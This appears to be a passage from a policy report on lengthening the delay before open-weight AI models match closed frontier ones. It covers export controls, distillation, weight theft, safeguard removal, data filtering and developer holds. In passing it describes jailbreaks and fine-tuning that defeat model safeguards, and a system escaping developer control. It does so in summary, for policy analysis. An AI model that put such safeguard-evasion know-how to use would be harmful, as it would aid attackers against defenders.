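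If the lag fell to zero, rules on who may use a closed model would do little to restrain anyone able to run an open one. Oversight of what happens inside closed companies would still matter, because a system can escape its developer's control before anyone outside has a copy. The July text requires large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators and limits on automated research would go much further. The leakage objection barely applies to duties like these, except to the extent that they slow closed developers and let someone less careful take the lead.

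Duties on open-weight developers have to take effect before publication, whatever the lag, because developers can't restrict or shut down other people's copies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Applying that duty to released weights would amount to a ban on publishing them.

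A testing requirement is less drastic. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal that would bar developers from deploying a covered model, explicitly including open-source release, unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. Developers could still publish the weights, but officials would see the model while they could still be kept private. This would help only with developers the US can compel. A Chinese company could release an equally capable model without taking part, and Americans could download it the same day.

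## How US export controls treat open-weight models

Congress can't make a Chinese company join an American testing programme, but the US government can restrict exports of chips, software and technical knowledge. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS can require a licence to send a controlled item abroad, and can refuse to grant it. Licensing is a practical way to control shipments of chips, but it is much less practical for a file that anyone can download.

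### The exclusion for published technology

US export rules do not cover most published material. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the federal code of regulations (eCFR), unclassified technology or software falls outside the rules once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model, so its weights easily fit this definition. Weights fit it less well if their licence limits who may redistribute them.

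Some published encryption software remains controlled despite the exclusion, as do files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS could in principle make a similar exception for powerful model weights. In 2024, NTIA recommended keeping the option to restrict certain future classes of weights if their risks sufficiently outweighed their benefits. But a new exception would bind only publishers within reach of US law, and it would do nothing about copies already in circulation.

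### The diffusion rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule on the worldwide spread of advanced AI, usually called the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, called this the first export control on AI models.

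BIS planned to refuse most licence applications, because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model. Companies based in the US or 18 other places, including the UK, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with US technology. It put no new limits on using a model through an app or API, so a customer in India could still use a model whose weights needed a licence to be sent there.

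The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". Its examples of the benefits included small groups researching defences against cyberattacks and small companies building translation apps. The rule's guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also state that they do not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

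Oddly, this exemption would have let a Californian company post the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations online for the whole world without a licence. If the company had kept the model closed and shared the weights only with one Brazilian hospital group, it would have needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse. In effect, BIS relied on companies' commercial reasons for keeping their best models private.

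BIS designed the rule to create a lag. It wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread around the world. For one class of approved companies, it set chip quotas that allowed clusters about 12 months behind those needed to train the most advanced models. In Toner's terms, this was a frontier target. BIS expected foreign sources to keep supplying models behind the frontier and thought controls on those models would not work.

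### A threshold that open releases would have raised

BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights when better ones were free. If C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, the licence threshold was

T = max(10²⁶, C)

The table shows two closed models over a year of hypothetical open releases. Training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations for model A and 6 × 10²⁶ for model B.

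| Month | Best open model is as capable as one trained with | Threshold (T) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 6 | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Licence needed |
| 12 | 8 × 10²⁶ operations | 8 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt |

The control on a closed model's weights would therefore have expired when open models caught up. With a lag of four months, it would have lasted about four months from the day the closed model first reached its level of capability. Any open-weight developer could have ended the control on a competitor's model by publishing a better one.

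Calculating C would have been difficult. An open-weight developer with better methods might need only 4 × 10²⁵ operations to match a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. If officials counted the open developer's own operations, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶, and the closed model would still need a licence even though an open-weight model was just as good. If they counted the operations the older methods required, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10²⁶. Exporters could classify their own models or ask the government for an opinion.

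The comparison also used an average of widely used benchmarks, although BIS was mainly worried about weapons and cyberattacks. An open model can match a closed one on general tests while still being worse at hacking. In that case, the rule would have lifted controls on the closed model's weights even though they could still help attackers more than the open model could.

None of this happened. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The replacement came 18 months later, and until then exporters didn't know which parts of the old rule still applied.

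### The order of 12 June 2026

The Trump administration then restricted the kind of access that the diffusion rule had not restricted. On the evening of 12 June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, BIS cited a possible jailbreak of the models' hacking safeguards. Lawfare describes the order as the first US export control applied to an AI model rather than to chips. Nobody had enforced the earlier diffusion rule.

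Khawam explains that Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whereas the diffusion rule had exempted foreign staff of American companies. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

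Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 for subscribers the next day and published the weights on 16 June. It advertised the model's borderless access, which was easy to promote given that week's events. Rio de Janeiro's city government also released an open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

The administration lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. This is only partly convincing, because although GLM-5.2 was a reasonable substitute for many customers, AISI put it about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, the ability that had prompted the order. The administration may also have lifted the controls because it got the safeguards it wanted.

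The order interrupted defenders' access for 19 of the 80 days between the models' launch and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, almost a quarter of the time available. Most Fable 5 users lost little hacking help because the model's safeguards already withheld it, but the security teams that had Mythos 5 lost more.

### The July dispute over Chinese models

In July, the debate shifted to Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put it within one generation of the American frontier. Sharma thinks Chinese companies are repeating Huawei's telecoms strategy by giving the weights away, selling services around them and profiting from customers' dependence.

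In March 2025, OpenAI urged the US government to consider banning Chinese-produced models in the countries that the diffusion rule treated most favourably. Anthropic has mainly pressed for controls on chips, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, doesn't support a ban on open weights.

A coalition including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla defended open weights in a public letter, on grounds that SiliconANGLE summarises as innovation, competition, customer control and sovereignty. In the version Microsoft (2026) published, the signatories write that a strong open ecosystem across every sector will be a better measure of American leadership than any one frontier model. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that open weights let organisations save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that open models strengthen safety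 and cybersecurity.

Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, so it has an interest in their success. The economic arguments in the letter may well be right, but they don't show how to stop a criminal from using Kimi K3.

A ban on Chinese models wouldn't necessarily stop that criminal either. Export controls govern what leaves the US, so keeping a Chinese model out would require other powers, such as those the Commerce Department used in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. American companies would probably obey a ban, and hosting companies might remove the weights, but someone planning an attack could still download them from a foreign site. A ban could also have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate its July breach. It would be easier to justify as protection against hidden flaws in Chinese models, or against dependence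 on Chinese suppliers, than as a way to preserve the lag.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes instead that the US make safer open-weight models a national priority, arguing that it will otherwise cede the global ecosystem to China. Better American models might win over ordinary users, but an attacker would still choose whichever model was most useful, and could strip the safeguards from an American one.

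China's government could do more to stop Chinese open-weight releases than any American agency. Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a July speech, which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for stronger risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness and control.

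### From weights back to chips

The replacement for the diffusion rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule, including the control-list entry for model weights. As of early December, the US has no general export control written specifically for AI weights, open or closed.

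The new rule concerns Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Earlier controls restricted shipping advanced chips to China, but a Chinese developer could still use the same chips remotely, for example in a Malaysian data centre. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the controls in this way. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers.

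"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

760 H100s are enough to run several copies of Kimi K3, but very few for training. If each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take over ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. An efficient model that needed only 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations would take about a year and a half. Splitting the work between linked data centres doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds their chips together.

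The test depends on who uses the chips and how many there are, so a Chinese company faces the same restriction whether or not it plans to publish its weights. This avoids the problem of controlling a published file, but the rule doesn't specifically target dangerous releases. It also can't restrict a model that a company has already trained.

It is still uncertain how strict the rule will be in practice. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Lawyers at Morrison Foerster think some of BIS's statements about those existing arrangements can be disputed.

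### Where controls can still act

Khawam argues that export controls work only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The US has now tried controls at several points between the chip and the user.

| Point of control | US measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to China | Licences since October 2022 | In force |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Licence above about 760 H100s' worth | In force since 19 November |
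| Transfers of closed weights | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Use of a hosted closed model | Order to Anthropic | Lifted after 19 days |
| Published weights | None | Outside the regulations |

Chip controls act earliest and can affect an open model before it exists, but the effect takes months to appear because a company has to train the model first. They also apply equally to chips used for a dangerous model and chips used for a translation app. An order restricting access to a hosted model can take effect the same evening, but it works only on closed models, so it mainly affects companies that already have safeguards. Controls on transferring closed weights help prevent theft, but they become pointless for a given model once an open model matches it.

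Critics think these controls burden allies and defenders more than attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without warning or any contractual remedy. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that most countries can't replace it. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and the cost of staying at the leading edge at least doubles each year.

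Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models as a hedge. They warn that this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so a country that adopts them to avoid depending on Washington may come to depend on Beijing's decisions about future releases, though it can keep the copies it already has.

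They also concede that losing frontier access is more a future danger than a present one, because most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings. A hospital in an allied country was probably harmed more in June by its unpatched servers than by losing Fable 5. If frontier models become a routine part of allies' defences, losing access will harm them more and give them more reason to avoid American suppliers.

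Other critics doubt that the controls achieve much. A contributor to Just Security calls export controls on open models "porous and ineffective" and would rather assess each model's risks and choose a form of release that suits them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt. It favours monitoring deployed systems, hardening them against misuse and spreading open-source tools for defence.

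Another writer in Just Security accepts that export controls may buy time and make it harder for a rival to reach the frontier, but thinks they can no longer determine who leads in AI. Someone who values the lag can agree, because a few extra months are worth having if defenders use them, even if China eventually catches up. The June order did badly by this standard because it took time away from defenders. Chip controls are more likely to meet it, since foreign hospitals rarely need the hundreds of chips that the November rule restricts.

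### Whether publishing weights is speech

The US could still try to control publication itself, at least by American developers. That would raise constitutional as well as practical questions, because the First Amendment protects publishing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

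First Amendment protection is less clear for model weights than for source code. Nobody can read a trillion numbers to learn how a model works, as a programmer can with source code, so a court might regard publishing weights as closer to handing over a machine. On the other hand, researchers study and share weights as part of their work, and models are made to produce text. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

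Such protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required officials to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to stop a film, and prove their case there. A similar system for weights might give BIS 30 days to object to a release. That would be far less disruptive than a licence review with no deadline, and it would fit within a lag of a few months.

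Foreign companies publishing from abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download their models might be able to. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. A ban on downloading Chinese weights could face a similar objection, though it is still uncertain whether weights count as speech.

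If weights do count, the government would also have to show that a restriction prevents real harm. The lag makes this especially difficult for American open models. When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, Americans could already download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the government would have to explain what harm keeping Ergo private would have prevented.

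## Can the delay be lengthened on purpose?

Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lag without any law, because each chooses when to publish. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. One developer acting alone can usually add only weeks. Other proposals would slow followers, protect closed weights from theft, or leave dangerous knowledge out of open models.

### Z.ai's two-week hold

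Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Z.ai said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than planned, while Anthropic found that the company was training for it on purpose. Both can be true because, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but didn't intend such a large jump in its ability to exploit them.

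Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the hold. Z.ai had already tested it with Chinese security teams, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). These teams weren't necessarily the partners in the hold. The tests found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of them, and the rest were under embargo, according to baeke.info (2026). Under the usual 90-day rule, a software maker that learned of a flaw on 14 August would have had until 12 November to fix it, 76 days after the weights came out. Unless Z.ai had reported most of the flaws much earlier, the two-week hold was too short for software makers to fix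 them.

Z.ai described three kinds of safeguard: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with a downloaded copy, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to defeat the safeguards in most of their attempts, so the extra hardening probably achieved little.

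It is also unclear what assessment result would have stopped the release. Z.ai's model card lists scores on 16 benchmarks, but it doesn't include the results of the security assessments or the mark needed to pass them. Z.ai had announced the approximate release date before finishing the assessments, and it kept to that date. If no result could have postponed the release, the hold gave people notice but didn't work as a test.

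Z.ai's two-week hold was also not much longer than an ordinary gap between announcement and weights. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model and, if Wagner is right, hadn't given safety as a reason. Z.ai's hold was three days longer than that, and 11 days longer than the three-day gap for its own GLM-5.2.

The hold doesn't seem to have covered the whole model family, either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had released the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence while the main model's weights were still due. The main model's licence is a little stricter. Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion need a security review before they can offer GLM-5.3 as a service, according to the Chinese news site IT Home (2026). That might lead the largest cloud providers to watch for misuse, but an attacker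 can rent the model from a smaller provider.

Waiting to publish weights is harder for a developer that is short of computing power. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand, Scientific American reported. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the customers Moonshot has to turn away.

### Longer holds

A developer can make a model's release depend on a condition that the model might fail to meet. Özcan and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, citing safety. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as they feared an attacker would. Even this version was weaker than OpenAI's closed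 model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk, and OpenAI published the weights.

This is a better test than checking whether the published model refuses harmful requests, because it measures what the model can still do after someone removes the refusals. But OpenAI set its own threshold and judged its own results. A developer whose model fails such a test has to give up the release, or postpone it until the capability is no longer new, while competitors can go ahead with theirs.

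A simpler policy is to publish a model only after a newer one has replaced it. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, a month after launching Grok 4. This policy costs the developer little, since its paying customers have already moved to the newer model. But stronger open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 were already available, so xAI's wait did not lengthen the lag. Waiting adds time only if the model would otherwise have been the first open-weight model to reach some dangerous capability.

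### Different access for different models

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show to be safe. Most models could stay fully open. Above a risk threshold, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as medical researchers apply for access to health records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting its weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because formal international standards take too long to negotiate.

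The delay could be permanent for models in the most restricted tier. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them.

Tiers add time only if developers with similar models put them in similar tiers, and in 2025 they didn't. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological and similar weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. The scores show how little one company's caution achieves if another doesn't have to run the same tests, although they don't show that R1 was equally useful for making weapons.

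Vetted researchers can also leak the weights. If 500 people each have a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 92%. A sandbox largely avoids this problem, but its operator can see what researchers are doing and can shut them out, so researchers lose much of the privacy and permanence that make open weights attractive. Somebody also has to pay for the vetting, monitoring and computers.

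### Making distillation harder

Distillation saves followers time, so preventing it should lengthen the lag. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of US models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026).

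Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended it during talks in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

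Lambert thinks the simplest explanation for GLM-5.3 is that Z.ai is very good at its work, and notes that it has been developing this line of models for longer than almost anyone else. Z.ai used AI agents to build practice tasks that its staff couldn't have produced fast enough, and a separate AI grader to score the attempts. That takes engineering skill as well as access to a stronger model. But by Anthropic's account, American models helped solve and grade some of Z.ai's hacking exercises, so skill and access to stronger models overlap as explanations.

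A rough formula shows how much depends on the answer. If followers would need W months without distillation, and it saves them a share s of that time, the lag is

L = W × (1 − s)

If the lag is four months and s is 50%, blocking distillation completely would double the lag to eight months. If s is 10%, it would add only about two weeks.

No measure blocks distillation completely. Anthropic's classifiers pass suspected attempts to a weaker model, and OpenAI hides the full chain of thought of its reasoning models, partly so that competitors can't train on it. Both measures affect honest customers, who sometimes get a worse answer or can't check how the model reached it. A determined follower can spread its requests over many accounts, buy access through an intermediary, or use whichever American company has the weakest controls. Once the follower publishes a model trained this way, other developers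 can distil that model without asking anyone.

### Protecting weights from theft

Better security can stop a thief from ending the lag early, though it doesn't slow open-weight developers down. It has to cover every company that holds a frontier model, as well as the data centres and partners that handle the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and set out five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers.

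A large model is harder to steal because its weights take longer to copy. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If a thief could copy out only one gigabyte a day without setting off an alarm, stealing a model the size of GLM-5.2 would take just over four years. A faster theft might still succeed before anyone reacted to the alarm, and an employee with physical access might bypass the limit. Tight controls also slow down the company's own researchers.

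Suppose thieves succeed at a constant rate of λ a year. During a lag of L years, the average time before either a theft or the open release is

(1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

With λ at 0.25 and a lag of five months, the chance of a theft during the lag is about 10%, and the average lag falls from five months to 4.75. Perfect security would add about eight days on average. Nine times out of ten, no theft occurs and the lag stays at five months, but a theft may shorten it by months. A state that steals a model also has good reason to keep it to itself, so criminals might still have to wait for the open release.

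### Open models that lack one dangerous skill

Developers could also publish their models on time but leave out knowledge that helps people make weapons. This would lengthen the lag in one field, such as biology, and leave it unchanged for translation or ordinary programming.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their filter picked out suspect documents by keyword and checked them with a classifier, which took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on tests of the dangerous topics but as well as the others on unrelated tests.

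The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after the main training could withstand.

Hardware wouldn't stop an attacker from doing this much training. It takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual estimate of 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A single H100 chip could do that in under nine hours. Finding hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text and knowing which of it is correct would be harder. A state laboratory could probably manage that, but a novice, whom the filter is mainly meant to stop, might not.

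Filtering has a serious gap, though, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its knowledge. The experiment measured knowledge, not success in making a weapon, so it doesn't show how many months filtering would add.

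Later work tries to deal with dangerous documents that a filter misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues train a model so that its dangerous knowledge collects in certain parameters, which they then delete. In tests on small models, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an older method that removes knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues also mention defences that make a model hard to retrain and encryption that lets only people with a key modify it, but they regard both as early-stage.

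Filtering the initial training data is less promising for delaying hacking capabilities. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to Z.ai every improvement came from post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on practice tasks. Filtering the base model's data therefore wouldn't have removed the practice that made GLM-5.3 so much better at exploits. A developer would also have to leave out some of the practice tasks, as Moonshot AI reportedly did before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. But this would make the model less useful to defenders, who need to know whether an attacker could use a flaw when deciding which flaws to fix first.

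### How many developers have to agree

A common objection to all attempts at restraint is that a single developer can end the delay by publishing. This is true, because the lag for a capability c ends with the earliest open-weight model that has it. If developers would publish such a model at times t₁, t₂ and so on, in order, then

t_open(c) = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = t₁

But a developer can't end the delay until it has a capable model. If only the first developer holds back, for h months, the lag grows by

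min(h, t₂ − t₁)

months. Suppose four developers would be ready to publish 5, 6, 8 and 11 months after the closed model.

| Extra delay wanted | Developers who must hold back |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 6 months | 3 |
| 12 months | All 4, and any newcomers |

The cooperation needed rises from very little for a short hold to a great deal for a long one. The hold in the last row is the hardest to achieve because falling training costs keep bringing in newcomers.

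The 2026 releases give a rough idea of the gaps between models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. Kimi K3 followed after 41 days, GLM-5.3 after another 32, and Kimi K3.1 Pro after another 68, an average of 47 days. A developer acting alone could therefore expect to lengthen the delay by perhaps a month or two before a competitor made its restraint pointless. Anything longer would have needed at least Z.ai and Moonshot AI to agree, and probably DeepSeek and Alibaba too.

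The number of developers that would have to hold back also depends on the skill. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on finding software flaws, DeepSeek's latest V4-Pro 83.3% and Kimi K3 80.0%. Z.ai couldn't have kept that skill out of open weights for long by itself if the other two companies were willing to publish. GLM-5.3 was far ahead of Kimi K3 at building exploits, which is a more worrying skill. If no other developer had filled the gap, Z.ai could have kept that skill out of open weights until at least early November by holding back one model. Moonshot AI deliberately weakened the same skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the delay might have lasted longer without any formal agreement.

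Such restraint is fragile when many companies are involved. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others, the chance that all five keep it is 59%. With ten developers it is 35%. The company that breaks the promise also gets the most attention and customers, because it has the only open model of its kind.

A government can bind several developers at once, and China's government matters most for open weights. From June 2026, its commerce ministry led private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The latter could lengthen the lag for everyone else without a treaty. By late October China had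 new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said they were "not the end of open weight".

Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may introduce a tiered system of its own. But it also explains that Beijing supports open weights because they help spread Chinese technical standards abroad, build up the domestic chip industry and protect against US restrictions on computing power. American chip controls may therefore slow Chinese developers while giving their government another reason to let them publish their models' weights.

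A narrow agreement between the US and China would be easier to reach than a general delay. Both governments could require the same tests before release and withhold only models that give substantial help with dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds that developers set in advance. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to its report, though it doesn't represent those companies' positions, and it lists no contributors from Z.ai, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek. Anyone could check compliance by testing the published weights, but that would reveal a violation too late to prevent the release. Inspectors would need access before publication, which companies and governments are much less willing to give.

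### What a few weeks are worth

People who favour short holds reply that even a few weeks help if somebody uses them. GLM-5.3 came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and without its two-week hold it might have come out after 129. In two weeks, about one industrial plant in 26 has its yearly maintenance stop, if the stops are spread evenly, and Firefox ships about two updates. A company that needs 164 days to find a flaw, fix it and install the repair would have finished three weeks after GLM-5.3's release, so a five-week hold would have given it enough time.

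An announced hold also lets defenders know roughly when a model will be released, which the ordinary lag doesn't. From 14 August, anyone who followed the news knew that a model much better at hacking would be free to download in about two weeks. That is enough time for a hospital to take its old scanners off the internet and make sure its backups work, though not to replace the scanners.
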